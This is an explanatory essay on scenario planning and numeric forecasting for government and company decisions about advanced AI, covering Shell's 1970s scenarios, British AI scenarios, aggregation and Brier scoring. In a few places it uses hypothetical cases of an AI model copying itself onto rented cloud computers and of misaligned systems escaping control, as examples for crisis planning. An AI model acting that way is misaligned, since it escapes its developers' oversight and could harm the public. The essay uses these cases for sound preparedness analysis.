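# Scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting for strategic decisions about advanced AI

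## What are the two methods, and which AI decisions are they meant to inform?

Scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting are two methods of preparing for an uncertain future. Scenario planners build several contrasting scenarios, each a coherent account of how things could go, and test a plan against all of them. Forecasters assign a probability to an event, or a range to a quantity, and word the forecast so that somebody can check it later. Companies and governments use both methods for advanced AI because they have to make expensive choices about it before they know how fast it will improve or what it will do.

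A minister may have to decide whether to pay now for the capacity to respond to a severe AI incident, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to notice the copying, and a department would need responsibility for the response and the legal power to make a cloud company shut machines down. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a government can work out what it would need without knowing how likely the event is. The minister must still weigh the spending against other uses of the money.

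A scenario planner would give the minister something like the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five possible worlds for British policymakers. AI progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but security measures contain most harms in the first and struggle in the second. In two middle scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", it outperforms experts at virtually all of them, and misaligned systems (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend) pose severe risks. Officials would consider where the proposed response unit would help in each scenario and where it would be too small. "Open Frontier" is useful for this because the unit would still be needed there despite slow progress.

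Mengesha and colleagues tried a more detailed version of the exercise. They assembled 28 crisis scenarios, listed 65 capabilities a government might need, and rated 13 of them. They judged that a government could not generally improvise 12 of these in time. The result is more a demonstration of the method than a finding, because the research team supplied the ratings itself, with at most two per capability.

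A forecaster would write a much shorter document. It might give a 6% chance (an invented figure) that an AI system outside its developer's control will cause more than £1 billion of damage in Britain by the end of 2029, with a named auditor as judge. The date, threshold and judge allow the question to resolve, which means to settle as yes or no under rules fixed beforehand. But the minister most wants to know whether the unit would change that probability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, observe that a 20% chance of an event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would shift it. A more useful forecaster would add a conditional forecast, giving the chance of that much damage if the unit exists and the chance if it does not.

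Britain's current system for assessing national security risks leans towards estimating likelihoods. Officials rank threats in the National Security Risk Assessment by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they leave out emerging risks that are more than two years away or expected less than once in 100,000 years. Some forecasters now put the likelihood of severe AI risks well above that threshold. The two-year limit is probably the tighter constraint, at least for any capacity that takes longer than that to build.

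### Plausible, probable and best guess

A future is plausible if its parts fit with each other and with what people know today, and probable if it has a good chance of happening. Planners often need only a plausible future. Defence ministries, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the same way.

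Scenario planning and forecasting are hard to keep separate in practice. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope and says they "are not predictions". Yet in its key findings it tells readers to expect a highly concentrated market in frontier AI (the most capable systems) and continued global competition. These are forecasts, but they are hard to grade because they have no numbers attached.

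A set of scenarios also differs from a scenario forecast, which is a single detailed story presented as close to a best guess. A prominent example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It resembles one of the government's narratives, but its timing was meant as a prediction. Sarma and colleagues record that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

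### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The case for leaving probabilities out goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, because "the situation dealt with is in a high degree unique". The arrival of advanced AI is uncertain in this sense, because there is no set of similar arrivals to pool the way an insurer pools houses.

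Deep uncertainty is a later and broader idea. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Because disagreement is enough, a minister faces deep uncertainty when two experts give firm but conflicting probabilities.

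Advanced AI seems to meet every condition. Researchers dispute whether present methods will scale up to general ability, how fast economies will absorb it, and whether using AI to do AI research would speed everything up. On probabilities, Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points out that forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, and that many questions about catastrophic AI risk have no clear set of similar events. Values differ too. An official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation quite differently. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

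An opposing school holds that none of this is a reason to avoid giving a probability. Between the world wars, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea of subjective probability, a degree of belief revealed by the bets a person would accept. Someone whose degrees of belief are inconsistent is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Suppose an official will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if a severe AI incident occurs by 2030, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if none does. The official will have spent £1.20 and will collect only £1, whichever happens. Milton Friedman later rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event.

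Knight had already conceded that in a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how a person acts, because they turn an opinion into odds anyway. For example, if the minister's response unit costs C and would prevent damage worth L if the incident happened, paying for it makes sense on average when the probability of the incident exceeds C/L. With invented figures of £50 million for the unit and £2 billion for the damage, the break-even probability is 2.5%. A minister who weighs only money and refuses to pay is acting as if the probability were lower than that, whether or not anyone writes down an estimate.

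The economist John Kay, who wrote *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) with Mervyn King, replies that rational people decline to bet on most things, and that the sensible response to uncertainty is generally "I don't know". This works for horse races, one of his examples, but less well for the minister, since refusing to fund the unit is also a choice. Kay is more convincing when he warns that several guesses at the same quantity do not add up to a probability distribution. In the calculation above, the £2 billion is at least as doubtful as any probability, so the 2.5% derived from it is doubtful too.

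A person who must act can always state a probability, but it may not deserve much weight. How much it deserves is partly an empirical question. Knight saw that one might study it by grouping a single person's decisions and looking for regularity in them, though he expected this to work only "within narrow limits". Forecasting researchers now do roughly this when they collect many numeric forecasts from the same people and check their calibration, meaning whether things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It is much less clear whether good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions carries over to long-term, vague ones about AI.

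### The decisions at stake

The response unit is one of many choices that companies and governments face. They differ in how easily anyone can undo them and in how long they take to have any effect. As a rough guide:

| Decision | Can they undo it? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Company: train a larger model | It can stop the run but not recover the money | Long, if it needs new data centres |
| Company: release a model | Yes for a hosted service; no once outsiders have downloaded the model | Short |
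| Company: tighten security | Yes, but a theft is permanent | Months or years, all of it before the theft |
| Company: pause development | Yes, though rivals may keep the lead they gain | Short, if it has settled the conditions in advance |
| Government: prepare for a crisis | Mostly | Short for naming a lead department; long for technical teams and legal powers |
| Government: regulate | Yes, slowly; lost firms and research may not return | Months to years |
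| Government: invest in research and computing | In part; stopping and restarting wastes money | Years |
| Government: negotiate with other states | Formally yes; trust is harder to rebuild | Often years |

A company can withdraw a hosted model on the day a problem appears, so that decision depends more on good monitoring than on foresight. The two methods matter more for slow decisions. Laws take time to apply even after they are signed, as with New York's frontier AI act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which applies from January 2027. Pausing can also be slow, because it can depend on what others do. Mengesha and colleagues note that under its February 2026 safety policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes any slowdown conditional on measures by its rivals that it can verify.

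Acting early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues include compliance burdens that favour large incumbents and research that never gets started, which are harder to see than a disaster that follows from acting late. They argue that the right timing depends on the field. New security measures should be introduced once someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, even in a laboratory, while labour policy can wait for visible effects on jobs. But the benefit systems that would cushion job losses take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for the losses before it starts building them will be late.

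One way to avoid the timing problem is an if-then commitment, which specifies a safety measure to be taken when a test shows that a model has crossed a stated threshold. Nobody has to predict the date. But carrying out the measure depends on someone already having the staff and powers to do it, so the minister still faces the original question.

### What the numbers measure

Many AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Some require AGI to match a typical professional, while others require it to match the best human experts. Others define it by whether it can automate AI research or cause economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

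Forecast dates for advanced AI depend on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap looks like an effect of wording. Sarma and colleagues cite it as an example of how the framing of a question changes the answers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria less demanding than many definitions.

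Forecasters may also be dating different events. A capability first exists inside a company, then spreads into products, and only later affects productivity or employment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, though software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. The response unit has to be ready when the capability first exists inside a company, or earlier, because a system can be dangerous well short of AGI.

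Forecasters who want something easier to check often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Benchmarks become less useful over time. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. After that, the leading models' scores were so close that the test was of little use for comparing them. Some models' training data may also have included the questions.

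A time horizon is harder to max out than a score on a fixed test, because it measures the length of task a system can complete. The usual source is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the testing organisation METR posts its measurements. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating an AI agent's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so the agent is expected to fail half of its attempts at tasks of that length. According to figures the Government Office for Science cites, the 50% horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes of human working time in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

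Measurements for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed human experts on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Even with the larger set, the upper bound of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was 2.3 times the central estimate.

### Judging the methods

Either method can be judged on its accuracy, its blind spots and its effect on decisions. Accuracy, the most obvious test, is whether events matched what the forecaster or planner said, but it can mislead on its own. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic did come, though of a different virus. The response still failed, according to Mengesha and colleagues, because the planners had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Checking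 for such blind spots is therefore a separate test. The third test, whether anybody made a different and better decision because of the work, is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what they would have decided without it.

Scenarios that claim no likelihood cannot be scored for accuracy as forecasts can, because a scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. Two other features of the British set protect it from refutation. The real future is expected to mix elements of all five worlds, so no single outcome counts against any of them. The set also leaves out any intervention by the British government, so a minister who acts on the scenarios changes the conditions they describe. Numeric forecasts of AGI had a milder version of this problem in early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues found none that had resolved, but those forecasts can eventually be proved wrong.

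Leaving out likelihoods also creates a practical problem. Ideally a plan would work in every scenario, but more often it works in some and fails in others. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning, concedes that someone then has to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

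## How are scenarios built, and what did Shell get from them?

In 1972, a year before the oil crisis that made their method famous, planners at the oil company Shell concluded that one of their two families of scenarios was close to inevitable, and they used the other to show managers why. Scenario planners today usually treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible, so Shell's success is weaker support for current practice than it looks.

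### From Kahn to Wack

The physicist Herman Kahn worked at RAND on nuclear strategy, which had no past cases to count. He and his colleague Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to Turnbull (2022), *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*. In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined a Hudson exercise on the year 2000. According to Andersson (2021), *Ghost in a Shell*, the exercise produced two main futures, a harmonious world of free trade and a "world of internal contradictions" with widespread protectionism and government control.

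Shell was then planning with a computerised system that forecast six years ahead by assuming existing trends would continue. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, the first of two articles in *Harvard Business Review*, that such forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. Managers come to trust the forecasts, which then fail at turning points. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was for American output to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

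Wack's first attempt at an alternative, at Shell's French company, was a two-by-two grid of scenarios. In the grid, natural gas was either plentiful or scarce, and France either kept its restrictive oil regime or liberalised it. The four scenarios led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". Many workshops still use this kind of grid.

### What Shell's scenarios contained

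Wack moved to Shell's London planning group in 1971. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought him in to get senior executives to pay attention. The group's four scenarios that year were growth as usual, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers did nothing with them. Wack thought this was because managers had no way to judge between them. When managers took a risk on drilling an oil well, by contrast, they could use geological theory.

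The planners therefore studied what each oil-producing country would want by comparing its reserves with its government's ability to spend the income. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend all the money, while Indonesia needed the money but did not have enough oil. No country had both the reserves to meet the expected demand and a reason to pump them that fast. Wack called this a predetermined element, something that has already happened but whose consequences have not yet appeared. For instance, water from heavy rain on the upper Ganges will reach the cities downstream within days.

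In September 1972 the group presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, a supply disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. In the B family, the world had enough energy. One B scenario needed three "miracles": large discoveries everywhere at once, producers willing to pump whatever consumers wanted, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. The planners used probabilities to discredit this scenario. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each oil region. If there were three such regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

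In 1973 Shell's planners went further and treated the disruption as certain, with only its timing, size and effects in doubt. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came five or fifteen years late, to measure the company's regret if it prepared too soon. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the future that occurred. By this stage Shell's scenarios were close to a forecast with alternatives.

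The planners were better at predicting direction than numbers. The embargo came in October 1973, about two years early, and oil prices quadrupled. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who joined as chief economist just after the crisis began, says he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that this proved correct. The scenarios were still closer than a January 1971 Shell study with "A Probabilistic Approach" in its title, which apparently allowed for nothing above $2.75 by 1975. That study's main fault seems to have been that its range was far too narrow, which is a failure of calibration rather than an argument against using probabilities at all.

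### What managers did, and what historians dispute

Shell's 2013 anniversary book says its decision-makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Wack claimed less, writing that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 presentations in the months after them. Shell did warn the governments of oil-importing countries, and it asked its larger operating companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios. Planners told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and told refiners to expect slow growth. Shell also gave its national companies more independence, which Wack believed helped them adjust. His article says little about particular investments.

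Jefferson's examples are mixed. A 1971 scenario with more coal and nuclear power led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business, in 1973. Shell sold its stake in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably. Later scenarios mostly restrained spending. They helped Jefferson persuade planners not to expand in chemicals in the mid-1970s or in refining in 1981. These sound like real benefits, though Jefferson is recalling his own successes.

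Most of the evidence comes from insiders, many of whom had something to gain. Wack and two colleagues founded a scenario consultancy in 1988, and Andersson points out that the historians who wrote Shell's corporate history were on the company's payroll. The dates are also uncertain. Wack gives the name "the Rapids" to the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says a colleague coined it for a report of October 1974. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios changed Shell's operations at all. Turnbull disagrees. He found evidence in Wack's papers that they influenced the company, and in government archives that they influenced Edward Heath's ministers. But he also argues that Shell used them to discourage nationalisation and interference in its business, which would make some of their influence lobbying.

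It is also unclear how much credit the method deserves. A BP study had foreseen a supply constraint by 1967, and other oil companies warned governments too. If Shell had an advantage, it was probably in persuading its own managers. Nobody has compared Shell with similar companies that planned differently.

Survivorship bias also makes the case look stronger. People tell the story because the crisis came, and a company that had prepared just as carefully for a crisis that never came would not be famous. Shell's later record is less impressive. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland were too optimistic in the late 1970s and gave too little weight to instability in the Middle East. When Jefferson began to suspect in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, only one colleague on the scenario team agreed.

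### The standard procedure

The usual form of scenario planning today, called "intuitive logics", developed from the work of Kahn and Wack. It has roughly seven steps, which the minister's decision about an AI response unit can illustrate.

1. Planners agree on a focal question. "What should Britain be able to do about a severe AI incident by 2030?" works better than "What is the future of AI?", because it tells them what to leave out.
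2. They list the driving forces, such as the price of computing, the quality of cyber defences and relations between the United States and China.
3. They set aside what is already settled. Models that people have downloaded, for instance, will stay in circulation. From the rest they pick the critical uncertainties, the factors that are both important and hard to predict.
4. They turn these into axes. One might run from AI systems that need constant help to systems that act alone, and another from a few companies controlling the best models to anyone being able to run them. Two axes give four combinations.
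5. They write a narrative for each combination, explaining how the world got there from today.
6. They work out the implications. If a few companies control the best models, the unit mainly needs legal powers over those companies. If anyone can run them, it has to find rogue copies on rented computers, many of them abroad.
7. They choose signposts, observable events agreed in advance as signs of which future is arriving. One could be the release of a downloadable model as good as the best private one.

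Planners can do the first five steps well and still achieve little. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios that allowed for the growth of commercial spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected them and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its traditional role. Some of the rejected ideas later shaped the centre's strategy. Chermack and colleagues also summarise a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on how the scenarios informed their strategy.

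### Two axes or many

A two-axis grid is easy to remember, but it draws attention away from every other factor. Morphological analysis keeps more of them. Planners list several factors, give each a few possible values, and discard combinations whose values contradict each other. If the factors are yes-or-no, the number of combinations doubles with each added factor, from 4 for two factors to 32 for five and 512 for nine.

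Nine factors with two possible values each produce 512 futures, too many to think through carefully, so planners test pairs of values instead. The factors form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, which makes 144 checks. Ruling out a combination eliminates every future that contains it, a quarter of the 512. This greatly reduces the number of futures left to consider, but one mistake can wrongly eliminate up to 128 of them.

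The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this approach for AI. It began with 25 factors, kept 9 as yes-or-no questions, tested pairs and triplets of answers, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios. Some of its exclusions are open to question. It ruled out a US-China arms race unless AI had already sped up AI research, although the two governments might race because they expected that speedup. It also left out the future in which powerful models are downloadable but there is no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. An official deciding whether to restrict such models would need to consider that future, because a restriction would do the most harm there.

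The centre may have excluded another group of scenarios by mistake. It judged that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of everyone else while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Both can be true if the leader is Chinese, so the rule, taken literally, removes every future without an agreement in which China has a clear lead.

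### The British AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science combined morphological analysis with workshops. Officials prepared the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with advice from over 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties and wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Testing each outcome against the others cut these to 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

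| 2023 uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Capability | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In these five scenarios, wide access always comes with poor safety, and narrow access with good safety. Five selected stories are not evidence that openness makes AI unsafe, though a reader could easily take them that way. Every scenario also contains serious trouble, because the officials deliberately left out any largely benign future to give policymakers problems to work on. The scenarios therefore can't be used to judge how likely serious trouble is.

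The vote is the hardest step to defend. Eight of the futures that lost had already passed the consistency test, so the experts rejected them for some other reason. Voting on scenarios one at a time can also make the set too narrow, because two similar favourites can both get in while an unusual future is left out. A safer approach might be to reserve a place for the coherent scenario that the experts like least.

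For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote the narratives and separated labour displacement from "adoption", making it a sixth uncertainty. Reviewers had pointed out that how widely people use AI is a separate matter from its effect on jobs. The Centre for Future Generations had dropped job losses from its list because it saw them as a result of other factors. Both choices are reasonable, but an employment minister would find the British set much more useful.

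The new set is better designed in some ways. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 4 for security and "Open Frontier" scores 2. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both score 3 for capability, but unemployment reaches recession levels in "Transformation Economy" and stays stable in "Augmented Growth", partly because firms there keep people involved in most tasks. Officials can compare the scenarios in each pair to see how much depends on things other than technical progress. "Take-Off" also breaks the earlier link between access and safety, because a few American developers control the best systems and security is poor.

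The scenarios still have gaps. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so no scenario covers a real stall. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it concedes that this may not hold. This is a serious omission for the response unit, which might first be needed when a company has a very capable system that hardly anyone outside it uses. Public trust has no axis of its own, although the office says it could be among the most important factors for adoption.

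Leaving out likelihoods lets departments share one set of scenarios without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve. It also makes an alarming scenario harder to dismiss by giving it a low probability. The drawback is that readers assign their own probabilities, often without noticing. The office sorts its scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off "based on current trends", so the middle group looks like the forecast, even though the office never calls it one. Having two scenarios in the middle helps a little, but a reader who counts two slow scenarios, two middle ones and one fast one may conclude that "Take-Off" has a one-in-five chance. Shell's managers had a similar set of unranked scenarios in 1971, and did nothing until the planners took a position.

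Leaving British policy interventions out of the scenarios has a clearer benefit. Officials can add a proposed policy to each scenario and ask what changes, without first having to subtract policies that the writers had assumed. But the starting point is then a world that nobody expects, and the 2023 edition calls it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In "Augmented Growth", the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards for AI, so the British government must have done something.

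### Scenarios written by machines

A language model can draft a scenario in seconds, which would let planners consider more futures and update them more often, but little measured evidence shows that this improves planning. The special issue of *California Management Review* that Chermack and colleagues introduced in 2026 received several papers on AI in scenario planning, but none passed review. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) cites research showing that model-written stories read smoothly but often contradict themselves, and that invented facts make them less credible.

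Their own program starts from an analyst's list of the actors, what they want, the events that could happen, and what each event requires and changes. Without using a language model, it searches for every outcome that a chain of at most five events could produce, and returns one scenario for each. Unlike those from morphological analysis, these scenarios include a path to each future as well as the end state.

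They tested it on wars among six countries, using data on their relations as of 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. Across the eight scenarios the program returned, five of the pairs went to war. By January 2026, three of those five had gone to war, and none of the other ten had. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time.

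That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had happened. Although the program started from 2021 data, they could still use hindsight in choosing which events to allow. A second test, on shipping, was easier. For the Suez Canal, the program's scenarios included both the 2021 blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but the set had only three outcomes: a closed route, diverted ships, or both. The program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

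## How are numeric forecasts made, combined and scored?

A numeric forecast starts with a question that a stranger could settle later. In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting site, asked whether a Chinese organisation would, before 1 January 2026, produce a machine that uses deep ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. American export controls target these machines. To count, a machine had to be able to process at least 140 wafers an hour.

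Without that threshold, a laboratory prototype that printed a few wafers a day might have counted. People could still disagree about whether a company's announcement of a fast enough machine should count if the company let no outsider see it run. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considers RAND's forecasts on the subject useful but sensitive to wording.

A question that can be settled by a fixed date is usually narrower than what the decision-maker wants to know. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped develop this one, was studying how export controls would affect China's attempt to make all the advanced chips it needs for AI. That was too broad, so Dang asked about the machines. An answer of "no" would not show that the controls were the reason.

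### From a base rate to a forecast

In an invented example, a forecaster finds 20 past cases in which a country tried to build a restricted technology by a set date. Three succeeded, so the base rate is 15%. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* passes on a mentor's advice to use the base rate as the first forecast and adjust it later.

Some evidence supports this advice. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting experiment that ran from 2011 to 2015, asked trained participants which of its principles they had used for each forecast. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that comparison with similar cases was the only principle associated with significantly better forecasts. This is only a correlation, based on participants' own reports of their methods.

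The forecaster then adjusts for evidence about this case. Suppose a newspaper reports that a Chinese factory is testing a domestic machine, and the forecaster thinks such a report is three times as likely if China will meet the deadline as if it will not. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by three, from 15:85 to 45:85, which is a probability of 45/130, or about 35%.

A lack of news should also change a forecast. If a 15% chance is spread evenly over a year, it should fall to about 8% after six months without a machine. RAND's forecasters could not make this update because the site stopped taking forecasts 13 months before the deadline.

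### Combining several forecasts

Suppose five people forecast probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60% for the same event. The mean is 22% and the median is 15%. The median is safer if the person at 60% has misread the question, but it discards useful information if that person knows something the others do not.

The choice matters more for quantities, such as the cost of an AI incident, because they aren't capped at 100% as probabilities are. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts seemed to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous misses were fairly common. Simulations showed that averages of such numbers may never stabilize, however many experts contribute.

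Averages of probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%. If each forecaster has a different piece of the evidence, each will stay closer to 50% than someone who had all of it, and so will their average. Extremising corrects this by pushing the average away from 50%. A common formula replaces the average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the forecasters share most of their evidence, such as a newspaper report they have all read, extremising makes the result overconfident.

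A prediction market combines forecasts through trading. If a contract that pays £1 when an event happens sells for 22p, the implied probability of the event is roughly 22%.

### Scoring the answer

A forecasting question can take more than a year to resolve. In December 2020, the site that became the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive posted a question about what share of the top chip-equipment makers' 2021 revenue would come from China. Sixty-three people made 84 forecasts before the question closed in April 2021, and the site resolved it in May 2022.

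The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An older version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question and makes the range 0 to 2. Published scores are easy to misread if you don't know which version they use.

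| Forecast | Outcome | Brier, 0 to 1 | Brier, 0 to 2 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Happens | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 80% | Does not happen | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| 1% | Happens | 0.980 | 1.960 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | Happens | 0.998 | 1.996 | 6.91 |

The logarithmic score in the last column is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score, which barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a Brier score of 0.16 for saying so and 0.20 for exaggerating to 100%.

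The Brier score also shows why averaging works. If the event does not happen, the five forecasters above have an average score of 0.087, but their mean forecast of 22% scores 0.048. The difference equals the variance of the five forecasts. The mean forecast therefore always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, and the gain is larger when they disagree more, though the best individual forecast can still beat the mean.

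Over many questions, researchers can break the score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

In a set of 100 questions, 40 turn out "yes". Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one question from another, and scores 0.24. A second forecaster says 80% on 40 questions, of which 28 happen, and 20% on the other 60, of which 12 happen. The 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, which adds 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.004 for miscalibration. Discrimination measures how far the two groups' actual rates, 70% and 20%, are from the overall 40%, and equals 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. The second forecaster therefore scores 0.24 + 0.004 − 0.06 = 0.184, which is lower (better) than the first forecaster's score, and is more useful despite being less calibrated.

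*The knowability of the future* (2026), the largest study of calibration so far, covers about a million resolved contracts on four prediction platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the prices implied, even early on when information was scarce. But prices can be well calibrated even if they reflect only base rates. Averaging across subjects also hides errors that matter to a security minister. According to Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site *Hayadan*, the markets overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections.

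### The intelligence tournament

The best evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. IARPA chose events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, since forecasters cannot show much skill on near-certainties.

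The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the IARPA forecasting tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers online, averaged their forecasts, and then extremised the averages, moving them closer to 0% or 100%. Each year it picked the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, which would be very unlikely if they had just been lucky. An hour's training in probability also made forecasts more accurate.

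The project reported beating the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and rival university teams by 30% to 70%, measured as reductions in the Brier score. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, gives a range of 25% to 70% against all the main rivals, across four years and more than 400 questions. The winners supplied these summaries, but IARPA collected the data and scored the forecasts.

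One of those rivals was a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Good Judgment beat it by 25% to 30%, and superforecasters beat the project's own market of volunteers by about the same margin. The similar margins suggest classified information did not help the analysts' market much on these questions, although the two markets may have differed in other ways.

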